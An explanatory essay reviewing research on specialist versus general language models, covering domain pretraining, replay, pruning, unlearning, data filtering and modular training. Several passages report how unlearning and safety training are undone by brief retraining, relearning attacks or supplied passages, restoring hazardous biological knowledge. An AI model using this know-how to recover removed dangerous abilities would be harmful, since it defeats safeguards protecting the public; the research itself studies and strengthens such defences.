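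AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over three or four decades (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). It could not generate this data by playing against itself. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, describes the 150,000 structures as only just enough. The program then predicted the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science.

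Hassabis looks for three features in a problem of this kind. It should involve a huge number of combinations, such as the 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions in Go or the roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes of an average protein. It should have a clear objective, such as winning the game or minimising the energy of a molecule. And there should be enough data to learn from, or a simulator that can produce more. In his Nobel lecture slides, Hassabis (2024) specifies that the simulator must be accurate and efficient. The rules of chess meet this condition because a computer can apply them millions of times without error.

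These domains are also mostly self-contained. The rules and the board position determine which moves are good, and knowing Roman history would not help anyone find them. Similarly, a protein's sequence largely determines its shape.

In a field like medicine, the basics a language model needs may lie mostly outside the specialised data. A doctor's note describes a patient partly in ordinary language, and understanding it may require some knowledge of jobs, families and diets. Medical text can teach some of this, but it takes most of it for granted. Good medical advice also lacks a score as clear as the result of a game.

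### Specialist and general language models

Political science offers a fairly direct comparison. ConfliBERT is a small language model pretrained on news reports, academic articles and policy documents about armed conflict. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares it with ModernBERT, a general model pretrained on two trillion tokens. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT on about 170,000 reports of terrorist incidents from before 2017, then tested both models on classifying later incidents into nine types of attack, such as bombing, kidnapping and hijacking.

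ConfliBERT classified 79.34% of the incidents correctly, and the general model 75.46%. They were almost equally good at recognising bombings and kidnappings. The largest differences were in three rare categories, which together make up less than 2% of incidents. Meher attributes almost all of the gap to these categories. But if accuracy counts every incident equally, they are too rare to explain nearly four percentage points, so the general model must also have made more mistakes on other incidents, perhaps by wrongly adding a rare label to a common kind of attack.

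The specialist won, so specialised pretraining can produce a strong classifier. But choosing among nine labels requires much less of a model than advising a patient or writing a program. Meher also argues that the advantage is shrinking. General models are now trained on so much text that it inevitably includes a good deal about armed conflict, while building a specialist remains expensive.

Most specialist language models are adapted from general ones, so they can only show what specialised data adds to broad training. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) studied language models for German medicine, where privacy rules make it attractive for hospitals to run small models on their own computers. They selected 7.3 million medical documents from a collection of 428 million German web pages and continued pretraining three general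 models on them. This additional training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so the researchers merged each one with its original version.

Extra medical training raised the average score of one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, from 59.08% to 65.28% on four German medical tests. Mistral-Small-24B, a general model about three times as large, scored 71.94% without any medical adaptation, so the training closed almost half the gap. The smaller model nearly matched the larger one on anatomy (65.19% against 66.67%) but was still far behind on medical exam questions (54.20% against 68.80%).

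Doll and colleagues also had another AI model compare written answers to medical questions. The smaller model's answers beat the larger one's in 9% of cases before the adaptation and in 31% afterwards. They describe the adapted model as competitive, which is fair for its size, but it still lost most of the comparisons. The larger model gained less from the same adaptation. Its test average rose to 74.94%, but its written answers became worse than the original version's. The adaptation also made the third model, Mistral-7B, mix languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12.

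Specialised training does not necessarily improve even a model's grasp of specialist vocabulary. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with UltraMedical, a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text. In one test, each model read an extract from a patient's record and chose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

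In the second test, the models judged whether a given word was jargon, meaning a term that a layperson would be unlikely to understand. Guessing would give 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, a statistically significant difference. The medical model tended to treat any word in a clinical setting as technical, including "tablet" and "addiction". Its accuracy also fell well short of its stated confidence when that confidence was high.

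This test partly measures knowledge of what ordinary people know, and medical text is a poor source for that, so the result does not show that the medical model had less medical knowledge. Keng and Sun raised its score to 56.1% by changing how much its existing components influenced the answer, without adding new knowledge. They conclude that fine-tuning had mostly made the model rely more on components that favour the answer "jargon". But they compared only one pair of models, and they could not separate the effect of medical data in general from the particular way UltraMedical's developers trained the model.

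These studies test different things, so their results do not conflict. Extra medical text helped a small model answer medical questions, and fine-tuning on medical text coincided with worse judgement about ordinary words.

### General models in an unfamiliar field

If specialised training were essential, general language models should do badly in fields far from text, such as robot control. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Claude plays robotics*. When models had to choose a simulated robot arm's movements themselves, the best completed only 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. No model could make a humanoid robot stand up from the floor.

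The language models did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a specialist program that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On the kinds of task its training had covered, however, MolmoAct did better alone, because the language models sometimes overruled it when it was right. Berman and colleagues then created three slightly different tasks in the same kitchen scenes. MolmoAct could not complete any of them alone, but it solved a significant portion with Claude Mythos Preview as supervisor.

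A newer test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), had general models control a whole simulated humanoid. Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

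Every model walked the robot to its destination every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts between them, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

This is a large advance on what Berman and colleagues reported in July, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Their study found that success depended as much on the robot and the means of control as on the model. The newer test shows that a general model can, with some practice, apply its abilities in a field far from ordinary text. It does not show that the model would beat a good specialist there, because the test did not include one trained on the same ten tasks. Broad knowledge may be unable to replace skill in handling soft or awkward objects.

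### Separate skills or one algorithm?

How far a developer can narrow a model without weakening it depends on what the model's general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A language model may have learned many different circuits, each for a particular kind of task, or its intelligence may come from a single algorithm applied to everything.

If the skills are separate, strong specialists should be possible. A developer could in principle transfer only the circuits that matter for chemistry into a smaller model, the idea behind the same paper's pruning experiments. Training from scratch might also work if the data covered every skill that chemistry builds on. Either model could match a general model at chemistry without being able to hack or persuade.

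If competence in every subject depends on one algorithm, a chemistry model as strong as the best general models would need all of it. Its developer could leave out facts about other subjects, but the model might be able to learn those subjects quickly if someone supplied the facts. Removing part of the algorithm to prevent this would probably make the model worse at chemistry too.

AlphaZero fits neither description neatly, because the single algorithm is in the training program, and each network it produces is a specialist. Producing a Go player requires running the training again. Current language models can do some of their learning after training. GPT-6.2 Astra's weights did not change while it practised with the humanoid, yet it could use its notes from that practice in new scenes. That looks like a general ability to learn, though it could also be a combination of many separate skills,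 such as reading images, writing code and correcting mistakes.

Keng and Sun found a more specific kind of sharing inside the general Llama model. They measured how well individual components could identify medical and materials science jargon and answer ordinary reading questions. Nine components ranked among the best 50 for both kinds of jargon but not for the reading questions, so at least some components are useful in more than one technical field without being useful for everything. One of the nine, used alone, identified materials science jargon with 76.9% accuracy, slightly better than the whole model's 73.9%.

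The parity network results suggest a similar compromise, in which skills are distinct but build on one another. A specialist would then need all the skills its speciality builds on, but no others. How narrow it could be would depend on how much its field shares with other fields. A chess program needs very little from outside chess. A chemistry model that can read papers, plan experiments and explain its results would need skills that are just as useful in many other fields, so it might know little outside chemistry but still be able to learn a much wider range of tasks.

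## When should specialised data enter training?

A chemistry model that draws on skills from many fields needs general training data as well as chemistry data, so its developer has to decide when to add the chemistry data. Most developers add specialised data last, by fine-tuning a broadly pretrained model on a much smaller domain dataset. This costs little because somebody has already paid for the expensive pretraining. A hospital or law firm with private records may have no alternative, since it cannot add them to the pretraining of another company's model.

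### The costs of adding it last

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can cause overfitting, in which a model learns details of particular examples instead of patterns that hold across the domain. Such fine-tuning can also cause forgetting, generally more when the model learns by imitating examples than when it learns through reinforcement learning. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured both effects in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and 12 domains, including legal documents, company emails and mathematics problems. Each model received between 300,000 and 30 million domain tokens.

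The loss on the training examples fell towards zero as the models memorised them. The loss on unseen text from the same domain fell at first and then rose. A developer can limit overfitting by keeping the version from the bottom of this U-shaped curve. That does not prevent forgetting, because the loss on general text rises throughout fine-tuning. The rise closely follows the formula

rise = A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + c,

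where D is the number of different domain tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the share of general text in the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated for each domain. More domain data causes more forgetting, and a larger model forgets less.

Because 1 + B·p multiplies N, adding general text has the same effect in the formula as enlarging the model. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. If 1% of the data is general, 1 + B·p is 6.44, so the first term shrinks by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4. For the smallest model and the largest dataset, this reduces the rise in general loss from about 0.7 to about 0.2.

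Researchers call this method replay. Developers normally use it to preserve general abilities, but Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance in the new domain. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. Without replay, fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction-following data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code to match the results. Replay also helped a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, improving its accuracy at web navigation by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by up to 2%.

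Kotha and Liang suggest that replay stabilises the first few training steps after the data changes and makes the model less likely to fit noise in a small sample. Replay helped most when pretraining had included little of the target domain. When they moved three quarters of the code into pretraining, replay no longer improved the result. This raises the question of whether developers should introduce domain data earlier.

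### Mixing the domain into pretraining

In March 2026 a team at DatologyAI compared the usual practice of using domain data only for fine-tuning with "specialised pretraining", in which the same data also makes up a small part of the pretraining data. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice and timing of data matter.

The team pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens. It used three domain datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, mathematical proofs and music. The music data consisted largely of tunes written out in letters and symbols. Domain data made up between 0 and 5% of pretraining, and general text made up the rest. The datasets were so small that most of the models read them many times. The number of passes is

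E = T × δ / D,

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ the domain's share of them and D the size of the domain dataset. A share of 5% gives 200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million, or about 33 passes.

| Domain share | Domain tokens read | Passes through the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 billion | 0.7 |
| 1% | 2 billion | 6.7 |
| 2% | 4 billion | 13.3 |
| 5% | 10 billion | 33.3 |

In fine-tuning, each model trained on the domain data alone until its loss on unseen domain text stopped falling. This makes the comparison fairer, because the models without early domain data could also make as many passes over that data as helped them. Early mixing still gave a lower final loss in all three domains.

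| Domain | Reduction in domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

On music, for example, early mixing needed about 114 billion pretraining tokens to reach the loss that the usual recipe reached with 200 billion. The last column compares the small model with one three times its size that had no domain data in pretraining. A figure above 100% means the small model did better, which happened only on proofs. On chemistry, the larger model was still much better.

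The reductions in loss were small, but test scores also improved in most settings. Accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice mathematics and up to 4 on music theory. Including up to 5% domain text in pretraining hardly affected the loss on general text. The models also lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they could already predict domain text fairly well and needed to change less.

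Pretraining a small specialised model costs more than fine-tuning an existing larger one, but the small model is cheaper to run. DatologyAI estimates that the savings exceed the extra cost after about a trillion tokens of use. Pretraining a specialised model therefore saves money mainly when the model will be heavily used.

### Why general text reduces overfitting

In fine-tuning, the loss on unseen domain text began to rise after about five passes, whereas the models could make dozens of passes during pretraining. The difference comes from the general text mixed into pretraining, which makes up 98% of the tokens when the domain share is 2%. The same weights serve both kinds of text, so a change that merely memorises one tune may make other predictions worse, and training on the general text then pushes the weights back. Fine-tuning on the domain alone removes this correction. The model that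 had already read the music data 33 times overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model reading it for the first time.

General text helps here mainly by limiting memorisation, whereas the simple tasks in the composite parity experiment taught skills that the harder task needed.

Other researchers also found that general text makes repetition safer, but they disagree about how much repetition is best. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 experiments on models with 101 million to 805 million weights. Scarce domain data mixed with abundant general text remained useful for up to 15 to 20 passes. A common rule of thumb is about four passes when all the data repeats. In the paper's formula, each further pass over the domain data adds less, while fresh general text keeps its full value.

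*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that far fewer passes over the domain data worked best: five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. One possible reason is that their domain data was less scarce. Distinct domain tokens made up 2.5 to 10% of the training budget, compared with 0.15% in DatologyAI's experiments, so five passes replaced web text in at least an eighth of training. Li and colleagues found that the amount of domain data made little difference within their range, but they did not test amounts as small as DatologyAI's. They also measured the loss after pretraining, without any fine-tuning.

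The kind of data matters too. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, a September 2026 study of repetition, found that general web text may reduce overfitting to repeated scientific papers but made no difference for repeated code. It suggests that the protection depends on how similar the two kinds of text are. It also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, overfit more to repeated data. Many large models now have this design.

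### When early mixing stops helping

Mixing in specialised data early adds little if general pretraining already covers the domain. The DatologyAI team tested this with English-to-Japanese translation, using models with 160 million weights and varying the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining. Adding translation examples early lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the pretraining text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

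Very small datasets are a more serious problem. With only 3 million music tokens, even a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token training run means 67 passes through the music, and early mixing could make the final result worse. With 30 million tokens, introducing the music only in the last 20 billion tokens, at a 1% share, worked better. That gives about seven passes, the same as a 0.1% share from the start, so the later start must have helped in some way other than by reducing repetition.

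The best share also falls as pretraining gets longer. On music, a share of 10% gave the lowest loss in runs of under 30 billion tokens, but 2 to 5% was better at 200 billion. The team modelled this by dividing the loss on unseen domain text into the loss on the training examples and the gap between the two:

loss = A·T^(−p) + C + G·T^q.

The first two terms give the training loss, which keeps falling as the number of pretraining tokens T grows. The last term is the gap, which keeps growing. Here p and q are positive, and all the constants except A depend on the domain share. The total is lowest where the two rates of change cancel out:

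T = (p·A / (q·G))^(1/(p + q)).

Beyond this point, more pretraining at the same share makes the model worse at the domain. The team correctly predicted from runs with shares of up to 5% that a model trained with a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. A developer could use such forecasts to choose a share without paying for a full set of long runs.

On music, including 10% general text in fine-tuning (replay) improved the usual recipe, but it still did much worse than early mixing without replay. In Kotha and Liang's experiments on code, replay alone matched the best schedule they found, so pretraining did not need to change. For mathematics and instruction following, their best schedules also introduced some of the target data early. DatologyAI's general advice to introduce specialised data "as early as possible" is therefore too strong, and its own results with small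 datasets also count against the advice.

### How long should specialists share their training?

A developer who wants several specialists can train one general model, copy it and specialise each copy. The longer the shared stage lasts, the better the starting point, but specialisation then brings smaller returns. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in models with 15 million to 1 billion weights that moved from general text to code or mathematics. They found that

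loss = A·D₁^(−a)·D₂^(−b + c·ln D₁) + E,

where D₁ is the number of general tokens, D₂ the number of domain tokens, and the other letters are positive constants. Increasing D₁ lowers the loss at the start of specialisation, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so further domain training reduces the loss more slowly. The formula implies that a model with less general training should eventually overtake one with more, but Liew and Kato found no clear evidence that this happens in practice.

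Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between the shared stage and the specialists. They sorted a large web corpus into 16 clusters of similar documents, trained one model on all of them, then made 16 copies and trained each on its own cluster. If the shared stage uses D tokens and each copy trains on another D′, the total is

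D + 16 × D′.

When someone asks a question, a program called a router passes it to the specialist whose cluster it most resembles.

A token of shared training can help all 16 specialists, while a token of specialised training helps only one. Splitting therefore starts to help more than further shared training when a specialised token lowers the loss in its own domain more than 16 times as fast as a shared token does. The best time to split may differ from this point. As the training budget grows, the best shared stage gets longer but takes up a smaller fraction of the total.

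To find the best division, Seto and colleagues trained small models with many combinations of D and D′, fitted a formula for the loss and found its minimum. For a model with 1.3 billion weights and 720 billion training tokens, this method assigned 340 billion tokens to the shared stage and the other 380 billion to the specialists, or about 24 billion each. With the same amount of computation, a model with 2.7 billion weights can train on about 350 billion tokens, of which 220 billion went to the shared stage.

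Across five fields, the 1.3-billion-weight specialists had an average perplexity 9.33% lower than that of a single model trained on general text with the whole budget. Perplexity measures uncertainty and falls as the loss falls, and this difference corresponds to a fall of about 0.1 in the loss. The gain was largest for legal text, where perplexity fell from 5.76 to 4.85. On general question-answering tests, splitting improved accuracy by 1.5 to 2%. The 2.7-billion-weight specialists did slightly better than a single model with 6.7 billion weights.

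These comparisons hold the training budget constant, but the 16 specialists together contain 16 times as many weights as the single model. When Seto and colleagues allowed only two specialists per test, accuracy usually fell by about one percentage point. Much of the breadth therefore belonged to the collection rather than to any one specialist, as in Drexler's model of many services.

### Do breadth and specialisation compete?

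General and specialised training compete for training time and for room in the network. In a small experiment, Seto and colleagues gave a model with 12.9 million weights two invented phone books, each with 80,000 random names and numbers. When the books had nothing in common and training time was short, accuracy was highest if the shared stage, in which one model trained on both books, took 20 to 40% of the budget. A longer shared stage lowered accuracy because one model could not memorise both books. When the two books were identical, more shared training was always better.

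Real fields share a good deal, including grammar and everyday knowledge. At 1.3 billion weights, specialists that skipped the shared stage did much worse than a general model. But at 125 million weights, they did better without that stage if training lasted long enough, so fields seem to compete more in smaller networks. In DatologyAI's results, a domain-data share of up to 5% hardly affected general performance, while 10% noticeably reduced it.

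We do not know whether the same proportions hold for the largest current models, some of which have more than a hundred times as many weights as any these teams specialised from the start. DatologyAI tested early mixing on models with 160 million to 3 billion weights, and the benefit on music grew with model size. Seto and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 100 million to 2.7 billion weights and used the 6.7-billion-weight model only for comparison. They found that larger models need more shared training before splitting helps.

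Both recipes produce better specialists, though the models still learn about other fields. Each 1.3-billion-parameter specialist was trained on about 364 billion tokens, of which 340 billion came from data covering every field in the corpus.

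## Can a general model be cut down to a specialist?

A developer who wants a model narrower than these specialists has to remove abilities from it or prevent it from acquiring them. Part of the appeal is lower cost, since a coding assistant, for example, has a lot of knowledge that no programmer will ask for. Michaud and colleagues also hope that narrow models would be safer and easier to check. They suggest that people would be less likely to lose control of such models, because acting independently in the world takes many different skills.

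Stephen Casper (2023) also argued, in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, that models in high-stakes settings should know only what their application requires. Developers can test for the failures they think of and train a model to avoid them, but they cannot do this for failures nobody has foreseen, such as a new kind of misuse. If a model lacks the abilities its application does not need, some of these failures become impossible. Casper's proposal allows for broad models, since many applications need broad abilities. An image generator, for example, can be useful for most purposes and still be unable to make fake pornography of real people.

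Casper distinguished whitelisting, in which the developer chooses which of a model's abilities to keep and removes the rest, from blacklisting, in which the developer chooses only which to remove. Turning a general model into a Python specialist requires a whitelist, while removing knowledge of dangerous viruses requires only a blacklist. Casper doubted that ordinary fine-tuning could do either well, because it trains a model's outward behaviour but does little to remove its underlying knowledge. Researchers had already undone the safety training of leading models with as few as ten examples.

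### Pruning and entangled skills

Pruning starts from a whitelist. The developer takes examples of the wanted task and measures how much each unit of the network contributes to it. Michaud and colleagues treat a unit and its incoming and outgoing weights as one group, *g*, and give it an ablation score:

s(g) = | average of [ L(θ) − L(θ without g) ] |,

where L is the loss on an example of the wanted task and θ stands for the weights. A score near zero means that the network does the task about equally well without the unit. The developer removes the units with the lowest scores first, until the network is as small as required. Testing every unit of a large model separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the scores there from the gradient, which shows how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly.

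Cutting a general model down to a specialist would be simple if every skill had its own units. To test whether skills are separated this way, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite of all three. The families used different bits, so neither depended on the other. They then tried to remove the second composite task while keeping the first.

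Some units mattered for both families. The researchers pruned each network as far as they could while a little retraining could still restore 98% accuracy on the first composite task. In many of these networks, a little retraining also restored some performance on the second task. This retraining was too brief to teach a composite task from scratch, so the pruned networks must have kept part of the mechanism for the second task. How entangled the skills were depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning permanently removed the ability to do the second task.

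A penalty during further training can separate such skills. The network minimises

L(θ) + λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights in g),

where Σ adds up the square roots for all the units and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A unit with weights 3 and 4, for example, adds λ × 5. A penalty on the squares alone would push less and less as the weights shrank. The square root keeps the push on each unit equally strong, so a unit that does little for the wanted task goes all the way to zero. After 10,000 steps of this training on the first composite task, the researchers could prune more units without losing it, and they could not recover the second task at any level of pruning.

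### A Python specialist

Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with distillation, in which a small student network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher network. They first used both methods to turn a network that recognises handwritten digits into one that recognises only even digits. Pruning reached 97% accuracy with fewer units and less data than distillation or training from scratch.

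In the language model experiment, researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion weights, and retrained it to predict Python files. For a given size and amount of data, this gave a lower loss than distilling the larger Llama-3.1-8B into a new network or training a new network from scratch. In this experiment, it was more efficient to prune the units immediately and then retrain the model to recover lost performance than to apply the sparsity penalty first.

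The researchers call this result tentative because they did not adjust their training settings for each network size. The comparison also leaves out Llama's original pretraining. That omission is reasonable for a developer who can download the model, but it means the comparison does not show that specialists take few resources to build from scratch.

Removing the units with the lowest scores gave a better model at first than removing units at random, but after retraining the two methods worked about equally well. In one comparison, the researchers removed half of the units and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. When the version pruned by score had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned version was at 1.301.

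Michaud and colleagues infer that the model has no neat division into "Python" and "non-Python" units, or at least none that they could detect with their scores. The estimated scores correlated well with the measured effect of removing a unit (0.80, on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all with the effect of removing a channel between layers (0.05), so a better method might find more structure.

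If random pruning works as well as pruning by score, then pruning by score has probably not singled out the abilities that aren't needed for Python. The researchers did not test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python, so we don't know whether the models became narrower as well as smaller. The experiment supports pruning as a way to save money, but it doesn't show whether pruning is useful for safety.

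### Unlearning, and how abilities come back

Research on removing dangerous knowledge from models has mostly used blacklists of topics. Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen topic while still performing normally on everything else. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on the unwanted topic pushes its internal activity in a random direction, while other text produces nearly the same activity as before.

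Researchers often measure unlearning with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biological knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Unlearning can bring a model's score close to that level, but a little retraining is enough to reverse it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU, an unlearning method, had suppressed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that nearly all of the WMDP-Bio score returned within 200 training steps. With earlier methods, even training on Wikipedia text restored the score. The paper's own method was more resistant to training on Wikipedia text, but not to training on documents about related subjects.

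Newer methods do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a technique that substantially lowers accuracy on the unlearned material after retraining, while barely changing general ability. But unlearning still usually hides knowledge more than it removes it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why good test results can mislead. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical on both English and Korean text. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights had kept something that no longer showed in its outputs.

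A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the same English model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. A possible remedy, then, is to unlearn the ability first and then distil the result into a new network, which copies the behaviour but has no old weights in which the ability could survive. Many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so the extra step may add little expense.

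Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) × θ(unlearned) + α × β × N,

where N is random noise, β its scale, and α a number between 0 and 1. A higher α destroys more of the old weights, so the repair by distillation takes longer but leaves less of the unwanted ability. At its strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation. These were small models, and the language experiments used networks with only 100 million weights. The method also depends on the first step, because a student of a badly unlearned teacher copies its faults.

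In Michaud and colleagues' comparison, pruning beat distillation partly because the pruned model kept so much of what it had already learned. This helps a developer who wants a cheap Python model, but it is a drawback if the developer also wants all the model's other abilities removed.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also filter the unwanted topic out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last part of training, they used a gentler version that ran these documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers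 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens about biological threats, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge.

Filtering training data by whole documents is crude, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In their most effective version, they used a classifier to identify medical tokens, replaced those tokens with a blank marker, and did not train the model to predict them.

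The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about a 30th. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse in biology, with no measurable decline in other subjects. The researchers needed 13 times as many tokens to retrain it to a normal loss on medical text as they needed for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. Filtering also became more effective as models grew.

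One reader of Casper's post objected that a model taught only harmless things would be like a rabbit that can't recognise its predators. Rathi and Radford's results partly answer this objection. Their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, and after training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused twice as many as an unfiltered one. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make them follow different rules for the two subjects.

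### Storing knowledge where it can be removed

Filtering requires the developer to find nearly all the unwanted text and to train a separate model for hospitals or laboratories with a legitimate need for the knowledge. Gradient routing addresses both problems by reserving part of the network for the unwanted topic during training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied a version of this method to biology in a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Training on a biology article changed only the reserved weights. For articles clearly about something else, the software switched those weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Articles with no label trained the whole network in the usual way. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

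Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 after RMU and 350 after strict data filtering. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

The method also works well when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights hold most of the model's knowledge of a topic, training on unlabelled text about that topic mostly changes those weights too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved weights were removed, its ability in Spanish matched what an ordinary model would learn from fewer than a million.

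Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After one training run, a developer could switch on any combination of modules to make versions for different users. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the results were close to those of separate models trained on filtered data. When half the labels were missing, the modular model had learned the unwanted topics about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. Much of that 60% probably reflects general knowledge of language, which helps predict any text.

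Both methods require training from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge within already-trained models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They added new experts, trained them on the hazardous text, and trained the old experts to handle general text without the new ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light form of RMU to the remaining model.

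In one of these models, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts lowered it only to 78.9%. This is the reverse of what Michaud and colleagues found for Python, presumably because Jin and colleagues had first trained the model to keep the knowledge in a particular place.

They then fine-tuned their models on ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for Qwen3.5, another of the models.

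| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| New experts deleted, then fine-tuned | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, which applies when the developer does the fine-tuning and deletes the experts before release. The third row applies when someone downloads the public model and fine-tunes it, and much of the score then returns. Deleting the experts had left the score at 62.9% before the light RMU treatment, almost the same as after fine-tuning. The two scores are also close for Intern-S2 (64.3% and 64.6%), but not for the third model, Gemma 4. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to have undone the suppression but not the deletion in two of the three models. Deliberate retraining on biology would be a harder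 test.

### Knowledge that does not separate cleanly

All of these methods affect related topics as well as the one they remove. In Jin and colleagues' models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of a general knowledge test but accounted for 57 to 75% of the fall in the score. Roland and colleagues accept that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap enough, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. This is a milder form of the obstacle Arbital described, that a general system has no separate module for each subject.

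Some dangerous knowledge is hard to isolate. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, so removing the danger could mean removing much that is useful. For example, a model might learn to plan cyberattacks from ordinary computer science textbooks. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating control over abilities as a goal separate from alignment, also lists such recombination as an open problem and recommends combining limits on data, training and use.

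Filtering also leaves a model's general ability to use information intact. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes such text prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. A company that keeps its model's weights private could make use of this ability by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

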